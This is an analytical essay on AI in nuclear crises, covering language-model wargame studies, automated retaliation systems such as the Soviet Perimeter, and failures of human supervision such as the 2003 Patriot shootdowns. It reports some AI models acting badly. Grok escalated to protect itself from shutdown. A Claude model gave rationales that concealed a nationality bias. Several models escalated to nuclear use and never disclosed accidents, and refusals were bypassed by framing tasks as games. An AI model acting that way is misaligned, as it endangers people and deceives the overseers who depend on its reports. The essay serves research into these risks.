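Accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's choices into all-out nuclear war. In one game it had chosen the final warning, one rung below all-out war. In the other, on turn 19 of 20, it had ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", and the accident moved that order up three rungs to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of the scenario about an imminent enemy launch.

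The prompts invited the models to tell the opponent when a move had been an accident, but no model ever did, and the opponents treated accidents as deliberate aggression. GPT-5.2's careful wording about military targets made no difference once the order had changed, and GPT-5.2 never told its opponent that the intended move was milder.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account of the tournament, says that when the models were losing, "they escalated or died trying". The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

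Payne offers two explanations for why the models avoided concessions. Training may make models able to learn escalation but not capitulation, or they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's rules could explain it more simply. A side that conceded while its opponent held firm automatically lost territory, and players were warned in the scenarios that they would lose allies or invite further challenges if they backed down. All-out war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. Human players who wanted to win under these rules might have avoided concessions too, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

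**Forecasts.** The tournament is also relevant to the Heritage Foundation's proposal to use AI to predict an adversary's reactions. Claude's forecasts were close to the opponent's move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. The forecasts were least accurate when the stakes were highest. In two deadline games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini's side. In one of them, Gemini wrote that this record might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but still predicted only a threat. A forecaster that learns from an opponent's past behaviour will be slow to notice when that behaviour changes, which is when leaders most need a warning. Because the opponents were language models, the accuracy figures don't show how well a model would predict a human leader.

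### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues asked models for single decisions instead. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, the model decides how far to escalate in a crisis. The rest cover arms control, stopping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and whether to acquire them. The escalation scenarios offer five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use.

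The researchers turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries in the decision-maker's role and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models from American and Chinese developers each answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses.

Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up from 8% of responses for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Jensen and colleagues fear that advisory software which suggests nuclear threats so readily could help make them seem normal.

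A model's caution in a crisis did not carry over to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the models that escalated least forcefully, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini declined in about 70% of cases. Some of these refusals may come from the format, which only let models cooperate or decline. When the researchers repeated a sample of the questions with "none of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, each time proposing conditional cooperation.

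The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 24% of prompts.

| Model | All five answers agree | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
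| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five runs for a particular crisis. An officer who asks once will probably get different advice and never learn that the model could have recommended a threat. If five officers ask separately, there is about a 67% chance that at least one is advised to make a nuclear threat and at least one is not. Each answer comes with a rationale, so each officer may think the advice has a solid basis.

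Consistent models are not always restrained, however. Gemini, the most consistent model, chose nuclear use most often (1.9% of responses) and also chose no escalation most often (58%). DeepSeek was less consistent. 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts to which it had also given non-nuclear answers, so much of its high rate of nuclear advice was due to chance.

In otherwise identical scenarios, the models' choices varied widely with the country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. France ranked alongside Russia, so a bias in favour of Western states can't fully explain the differences. Some of the variation may be appropriate. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of never using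 nuclear weapons first. The study can't show whether the differences reflect sound judgements about each country's doctrine or stereotypes in the training data.

Adding sentences to the prompt had a smaller effect. One version said that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. It increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. A version that mentioned a tactical strike affected only DeepSeek, by 5.4 points. In its 3 December summary, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Scale AI warns against treating any of these results as a ranking of the models' fitness to advise on nuclear decisions.

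### Why the results differ so much

Payne counts games in his best-known figures, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. An average game in the tournament had about 16 turns, so the two sides made a total of about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. Payne's tallies suggest that extreme moves were fairly rare in the tournament as well. Of roughly 650 moves, he counts 28 that were at the level of a nuclear strike or above and were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made a move at that level on the last turn of every game, such moves would make up only 11% of the total.

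That arithmetic explains part of the difference. The design of the tests probably explains much of the rest, because GPT-5.2 gave very different results in three studies. It chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues, but it always reached the tactical level in Payne's deadline games. The most extreme results come from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), in which models advised an invented country on the last round of a game. The country had nuclear weapons ready, its opponent had none, and a launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation. When the prompt was in English, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch every time, even when the country was already winning comfortably.

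The three tests reward different behaviour. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and the prompt did not mention casualties. Payne's game rewarded whichever side escalated further and often imposed a deadline, and each move provoked the next. The scenarios of Jensen and colleagues had no score and no opponent who responded. Their list of options also included both nuclear and conventional threats, so a model could appear tough without using a nuclear weapon.

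A small experiment suggests that the goal given to an AI is a likely cause of escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame in which AIs played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states in a crisis over a disputed border. The AIs set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the AIs again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When the researchers then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear use.

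League and Dawson contrast this with an explanation from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training data that contains much writing about coercion and deterrence but little about how crises calm down. Both explanations could be right, since an instruction to win may lead a model to draw on writing about coercion and deterrence. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot settle the question. They also cannot tell whether the free-form moves or the missing goals explain why their first two games stayed calmer than Payne's. Their result still matters because a military staff would normally give such an adviser an objective.

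### Instructions and languages that reduce escalation

If a model's advice depends so heavily on its instructions, better instructions might make it safer. Elbaum and Panter tested this with Rivera's wargame, running ten games for each change they made. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, as a hard case. One change was to lower the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, from 1 to almost 0. This reduced the average escalation score by 48%.

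Another change, telling the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation strategies before it acted, reduced the score by 57%. The number of nuclear actions fell from about six across ten games to none. A more neutral instruction, to balance objectives against the risk of an unwanted response, reduced the score by 28%, while a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because a user with no technical training can make such changes at no cost.

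The experiment shows that users can push the average escalation score in the direction they want, at least with this model. Scores still rose during the game under every treatment, though less steeply. But a lower score isn't the same as better advice. As Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, the wargame did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. GPT-5.2's restraint led it to lose every open-ended game in Payne's tournament, because its opponents learned that they could escalate safely.

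Touchent found that the language of a scenario, which should not matter, had a stronger effect. He gave nine models the same scenarios in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When its side was far ahead and had no need to launch, the figures were 40% and 0%. In its Japanese answers, the model often wrote about moral consequences and millions of lives, which the prompt had not mentioned.

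Touchent varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately to find out which was responsible. The table shows the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch even though its side was far ahead.

| Language of the prompt | Instruction to reason in English | Instruction to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

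The language of the reasoning had the larger effect. The top left figure is the most worrying. Without any instruction about language, the model had recommended a launch in 40% of runs with an English prompt. Adding a sentence that told it to do all its analysis in English raised this to 93%. Few people writing instructions for a military adviser would expect such a sentence to affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike.

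Switching languages is not reliably safer either. Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended an unnecessary launch in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese ones, but in 100% of French and Portuguese ones. When the sides were level, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended a launch in English but recommended one in 30% of Portuguese runs. Launch recommendations did not fall in Japanese for five of the nine models, four of which recommended a launch in nearly every case in any language. A Claude model translated the prompts, which might have affected Claude's results but would not explain the drop in Gemini's.

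Together, these studies show more fragility than control. Control over a system requires that deliberate changes have their intended effect and that other details don't change the result. Elbaum and Panter demonstrated only the first, with one small model. Touchent's results, and the low agreement that Jensen and colleagues found between identical runs, show that the second fails for several larger models. An organisation could write a good instruction, test it thousands of times and then lose the benefit when somebody translates the prompt or adds a sentence that looks harmless.

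### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and tests of newer ones are scarce. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes an informal experiment with versions of Claude, GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi. The experiment is weak evidence, but it suggests that newer models are still sensitive to details that should not matter.

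In one scenario, an AI system manages a minor naval incident for a government. All five models chose a diplomatic protest over sanctions and mobilisation. Fitoussi then added to the scenario that parliament would permanently shut the system down if it chose de-escalation again. Four models still de-escalated almost every time, but Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs and usually mentioned its own survival in its private reasoning.

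In another scenario, models had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery in a crowded district, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians and save 1,000 people on the model's own side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy was China and in none when it was the United States. In its written explanations, it used proportionality or the laws of war to justify whichever decision it had made, and never mentioned nationality. An officer who read only the explanation could not tell that nationality had influenced the decision. Fitoussi did not find this pattern in Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the same generation, so test results for one model may not apply even to closely related ones.

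*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a larger set of tests, on targeting with conventional weapons. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked several models, including GPT-6 Astra, to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied and often targeted civilians. Those that refused complied when the testers presented the task as a game. Touchent had seen the same behaviour. Several models refused his direct questions about nuclear use, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game. Refusing direct requests is therefore poor protection, since real military planning also uses games and simulations.

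This makes every wargame described here harder to interpret. A model may choose a nuclear strike more readily because the prompt indicates that nothing is at stake, and researchers cannot make the stakes real. They also don't know how people would have played. The studies by Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues had no human players for comparison, and the experts in Lamparth's study had no nuclear options. Even a human comparison would have limits, because wargames push human players towards action more than reality does, as League and Dawson note.

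The studies also leave out most of the conditions in which a real AI adviser would work. A military system would have its own instructions, classified documents and software tools, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately. An officer would then have to decide how much weight to give the system's answer, which the section on human supervision covers.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that a wargame with language models should not inform military planning or crisis response until it has a safety case that others can audit. Matlin would instead use such games to find faults in AI advisers. They suit that purpose because one alarming game is enough to reveal a fault, even though a calm one proves very little. League and Dawson have the more ambitious aim of running many games and varying one feature at a time, until researchers can tell whether the goal, the available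 moves or the model itself produces the escalation. Games between AI players are cheap enough to repeat on that scale, unlike human wargames.

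## Automatic nuclear retaliation

A leader can ignore a language model's advice, but an automatic retaliation system would launch nuclear weapons once certain conditions were met, regardless of what anyone wanted by then. Some strategists regard this loss of control as the system's main advantage.

### Why a state might give up the choice

If an enemy had destroyed most of a country, retaliating would kill millions more people without bringing anyone back, and it might provoke further strikes on the survivors. A leader might well decide against it, and an enemy who expects that decision has less reason not to attack. The threat of retaliation is also weak if the enemy's first missiles would kill the leader before he could order it.

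The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, provided that the other driver sees it and can still swerve. Similarly, a state can make a nuclear threat more believable by giving up some of its power to withdraw it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, point out that the usual ways of doing this, such as putting missiles on high alert or giving junior officers launch authority, still leave the final decision to a person. Automating the decision would remove that person. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the political scientist Dan Reiter's remark that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

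A state can prepare for its leader's death by giving somebody else the power to order nuclear retaliation. If it also wants to retaliate when the leader is reluctant, it has to make sure that nobody can withhold the order. The Soviet Union solved the problem of a dead leader, but experts dispute whether it ever tried to solve the problem of a reluctant one.

### How Perimeter worked

Nearly all the former Soviet officials interviewed in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. Such a strike might have killed the Soviet leadership. Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, was meant to make retaliation possible even then. It entered service in 1984, according to KPBS (2009), or in 1985, according to Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating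 the Soviet Dead Hand*. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains how it fitted into the wider command system:

1. In peacetime, Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order. After a warning, the top leaders (probably the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff) would hold a conference call. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command" from their nuclear briefcases. This launched nothing, but it opened the channels for a launch order and authorised a reserve command post to issue one under certain conditions.
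2. The reserve post had to confirm nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a network of radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors for this purpose.
3. The post also had to establish that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. A dead communications link was the sign.
4. If all these conditions held, the post could issue the launch order.
5. Special command missiles would take off and transmit the order by radio directly to the missile silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

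The main dispute is about how much freedom the crew had at step 4. Thompson (2009), a journalist at *Wired*, wrote that the officer in the bunker could still refuse, but that he would be surrounded by evidence that the enemy had destroyed his country and would have a checklist he had trained to follow. When Thompson asked Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, what he would do, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." Accounts also differ on the size of the crew. Beudot describes three duty officers, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson, mentions one man.

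Podvig says nobody outside knows how much autonomy the crew had, but that Soviet documents show the system never operated in a fully automatic mode. His earlier post, *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006), includes a 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, who oversaw military industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee. Belyakov complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. He would have had little reason to complain if the Soviet Union already had such a system.

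Part of the disagreement is about the name. Podvig uses "Perimeter" for the command missiles in step 5, which he calls only a communication system, while others use it for the whole chain from the sensors to the launch. The evidence is also thinner than the number of accounts suggests, because both Thompson and Podvig rely heavily on Yarynich.

### Why a secret system deters nobody

Belyakov wanted the automatic system to be switched on in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". The notification was essential, because an enemy can't be frightened by a machine that he has never heard of. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret all the same. When Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey answered, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*

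Thompson found a better explanation for the secrecy than habit. He writes, as quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), that the Soviets "also built the system to deter themselves". A leader who receives an uncertain warning and may be dead in ten minutes has a strong reason to launch at once. With Perimeter, he could send the preliminary command and wait to see whether anything exploded. This works even if the enemy doesn't know about the system. It is a good argument for a system like Perimeter, but almost the opposite of Schelling's, because the system helps by letting the leader keep his choice for longer.

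Other governments may not believe a state that announces an automatic system, because they can't see whether the launch program has a hidden override. In a game of chicken, by contrast, a driver can see the other throw the steering wheel out of the window. Podvig recalls that the United States greeted even a simple Soviet promise, the 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, with considerable scepticism.

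North Korea has come closest to publicly committing to automatic nuclear retaliation. Under a 2022 law, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack puts its nuclear command system in danger. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as an attempt to deter a strike on the leadership, which South Korea and the United States have simulated in exercises. The command system only has to be "in danger", so a conventional attack might be enough to trigger a nuclear launch.

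The law probably doesn't describe a machine that launches by itself. It also creates a command organisation to assist Kim Jong Un from decision to execution. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) takes this as a sign that humans remain in the loop. It suggests that surviving officials would carry out an order prepared in advance, for set missiles and targets, without reviewing it. The arrangement may not deter well, the analysis adds, because enemies may not expect it to survive the first days of a war. In 2026 North Korea went further and wrote rules for nuclear command and control into its constitution, according to Han's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026).

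### The proposal for an American system

Lowther and McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that the United States might need an automatic system because new weapons leave a president too little time. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Under their proposal, the president would choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces.

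They acknowledge that this differs greatly from Perimeter, because the system would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat" without waiting for an explosion or the president's death. None of the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 involved a nuclear explosion, so none could have met Perimeter's conditions, but any of them might have triggered a system that launches on warning. Perimeter's conditions also have a weakness, because once the system was active, a single bomb going off in Moscow, even by accident, could have caused both the explosion and the silence it was built to detect.

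Lowther and McGiffin are more cautious than their title. They write that AI is "no panacea" and that it cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play, as it learned the board game Go. They also discuss three alternatives:

- building forces that can survive a surprise attack, for example by moving missiles around on roads and railways;
- striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming;
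- placing American missiles close to an adversary, to press it into arms control.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that an American Dead Hand "should remain a dead issue". Lowther and McGiffin renewed their case in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that Congress has since called for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

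The best reply to the proposal is the first alternative that Lowther and McGiffin consider, which is to rely on forces that can survive a first strike. A submarine that the enemy cannot find doesn't have to fire within six minutes. They object that relying on such forces means accepting many American deaths in the first strike, but a faster launch would not stop the missiles already in flight. The president might still die before giving an order, but a state can prepare for that by naming successors who work somewhere else. 38 North points out, in the North Korean case, that a successor might hold back in order to survive. Anyone who wants retaliation to be certain will see this as a flaw, but a successor could make that choice no matter how fast the missiles flew.

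### Are automated threats more believable?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the commitment argument with survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect such an attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the AI system is on.

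Members of the public each read one version. There were few members of Parliament (MPs), so each read both versions, in random order. In the first study, the text also said explicitly whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The researchers removed this sentence from the later studies to make the test harder. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
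|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12.3 points higher | significantly higher | no significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for attacking anyway | significantly lower | no significant change | about 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of a mistaken launch | over 13 points higher | significantly higher | no significant change |

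In the first study, the share of people strongly opposed to attacking Russian forces rose from 10.9% to 20%. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or how threatening Russia seemed, so the researchers found little of the backlash they had expected.

The MPs' answers are harder to explain. In theory, people back down because they think a nuclear strike has become more likely, but the MPs became less willing to attack without changing their estimate of that likelihood. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Since the MPs saw both versions, some may also have guessed what the researchers were testing, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite evidence that this kind of design is usually sound.

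Schwartz and Horowitz (August 2026) draw a political warning from these results in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. Perimeter was defensive, but they argue that a state could use automation to protect a conquest. Russia could seize part of Estonia or Poland, switch on automated retaliation and leave NATO to choose between backing down and nuclear war. They write that respondents found automated threats more credible, which is true of the public samples but not of the MPs. They do not recommend such systems, but worry that some leader may be tempted by them.

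The experiments probably overstate the temptation, because in their scenarios intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on, which would be very hard to establish in a real crisis. Even in the first study, between 42% and 47% of people supported attacking. If a government also chose to attack, a person who had made the threat could still back down, but an automatic system would launch.

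### Deterrence gained and accidents added

The case for automation therefore depends on whether it prevents more wars than it starts. Suppose, for illustration, that a state faces a 0.10% chance of nuclear attack each year and that automation would cut this to 0.05%. Call the yearly chance that the system launches by mistake *f*. Then:

- yearly chance of catastrophe without automation: 0.10%
- yearly chance of catastrophe with automation: 0.05% + *f*

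Automation is a net loss once *f*, the annual chance of a false launch, exceeds 0.05%, or one false launch in 2,000 years, even on the very generous assumption that the system halves the chance of attack.

The calculation treats an attack and a false launch as equally bad, which is reasonable if either one leads to a full nuclear exchange. If a false launch were twice as bad, the limit would be one in 4,000 years, and if it were half as bad, one in 1,000. The calculation also assumes that people would never launch by mistake. If they might, *f* is the additional risk from automation. The calculation favours automation in one way, because it ignores attacks after which a human leader would have chosen not to retaliate but a machine would, causing a larger catastrophe.

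No test could show that a system meets the limit. As with warning systems, simulation cannot replace operating experience, and reaching 95% confidence would take about 6,000 years of operation without a false launch. Running many copies would not help much, because copies that monitor the same sky with the same software would make the same mistakes. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but nobody could have confirmed that the system met this design goal by watching it run.

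If serious alarms came as often as NORAD's threat assessment conferences did in 1979 and 1980, a system that launched on warning would face about 5,300 of them in 2,000 years. To stay within the limit, it could be wrong about only one.

A state could reduce the risk by switching the system on only in a crisis, as the Soviet Union planned to do with Perimeter. If it were on for ten days a year, the same limit would allow one false launch in 20,000 days of operation. But sensors and communication links are most likely to fail during a crisis, and an enemy is most likely to interfere with them then. The benefit is just as hard to measure, because nobody can observe whether the chance of attack has fallen from once in 1,000 years to once in 2,000, or work it out from a survey about Estonia.

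### The choices that disappear

When people are in charge, a false alarm can end because someone waits, as Petrov did, to see whether any warheads land. A system that launches on warning fires its missiles before that evidence arrives, and they cannot be recalled if the alarm turns out to be false.

Even after a real explosion, leaders have to decide whether to retaliate. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear detonation, because they would presumably have taken it for an accident. A programmer could add an exception for one explosion, but would then have to decide in advance how the system should respond to two, or to one in the capital, without knowing who had caused them or why.

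After a deliberate attack, retaliation can no longer deter it. A surviving leader could hold back to spare the enemy's population, or keep some weapons in reserve and bargain for an end to the war. 38 North similarly argues that a successor in North Korea could provide the political leadership needed to stop a conflict before a larger nuclear exchange. If retaliation follows an order prepared in advance, nobody has the role of making these decisions.

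## Human supervision: what it contributes and how it fails

Most governments that reject automatic launch promise to keep a person in charge. The safety this provides depends on what that person can still do after a machine has detected a threat, assessed it and recommended a response.

### What a person adds

A person can add five things to a decision to use force, and can lose any of them while formally remaining in charge.

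| Contribution | Example | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge | Petrov had learned to expect hundreds of missiles, not five | The person sees only what the machine displays |
| Doubt | Officers in 1980 disbelieved numbers that did not follow the pattern of an attack | A long run of correct answers makes checking seem pointless |
| Delay | Commanders confer, or telephone the other side | The recommendation arrives with a minute left |
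| Power to refuse | An officer declines to approve a strike | Orders and training treat approval as normal |
| Responsibility | A court can ask someone to explain the decision | The person who approved it could not have understood or changed it |

Delay can be useful. At a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), one panellist argued that slow responses and human diplomatic channels help to calm a nuclear crisis.

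The United States designs its nuclear command system to limit the power to refuse an order. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, says the country has little need to automate its chain of command because it trains its forces to carry out a president's nuclear order and is confident they would. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, adds that the system is meant not to depend on one person refusing to turn a key. If crews are unlikely to refuse, people have to raise doubts earlier, when officers assess a warning and draft the options, which are the steps where AI is most likely to take over work.

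### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system designed to shoot down aircraft and missiles. A person must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how the Army came to rely on the system's automatic mode. Engineers adapted the automatic firing logic from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot worked in much more crowded airspace, where objects were easier to misidentify, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley warned of the danger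 in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's 2003 investigation later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

In March 2003 a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the equipment that should have identified it as friendly had probably lost power, although it appeared to the crew to be working. The computer of a Patriot missile battery classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 radar tracks, according to FlightGlobal. They had less than a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

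The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary states that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". It adds that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A short delay would therefore probably have corrected the error, even if nobody in the crew had spotted it.

Commanders then tried to give themselves a second look before firing. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire wanted to prepare and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no missile, but the interceptor's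 own seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the pilot was killed. Hawley believes that the officer either did not know that the order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, point out that in some of the 2003 incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The shootdowns therefore can't be blamed only on the automatic mode. American rules already required "positive human control" over such systems, but Hawley writes that nobody had clearly defined the term and that "a warm body" at the controls often satisfied the requirement.

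### Why supervisors stop supervising

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, as the Tornado's attackers did. It also produces errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

One cause is boredom. After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are very poor at watching a system that rarely needs them, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do so reliably.

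Skill also fades. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how automation has made flying much safer but has given pilots less practice at handling difficult situations, so they may be least able to take control when it matters most. The Army made this problem worse for Patriot crews by choosing to reduce both their training and their experience after 1991. More generally, Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how a tool that lightens mental work also encourages people to hand over their judgement.

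Supervision can also fail because reviewers have too much to check. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in an American army corps, using a targeting tool called the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If the 20 handle as many targets, each is responsible for more than 100 times as many as a member of the earlier cell. A reviewer who receives 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each, with no breaks.

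Finally, software may filter out a sensor reading or an option before a human reviewer sees it, and the reviewer can't easily notice that it is missing.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy from features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

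Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

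Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who had got every practice round wrong.

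These figures measure reliance on the advice, which isn't always a mistake, because the advice was often right. The participants also averaged only 53% in the practice rounds, where guessing would give 50%. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so the results may be weak evidence about trained operators.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, except for the practice scores.

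| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most useful for judging a supervisor, and its figures are twice as high as those in the second. Even so, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. Their training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later.

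The last row is less reliable. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the person's first answer. But 702 people with five easier rounds each would have received AI advice about 1,560 times in total, and the public figures come from 1,592 rounds. The figures therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed, and many of the people who "rejected" right advice may have kept an answer that was already right.

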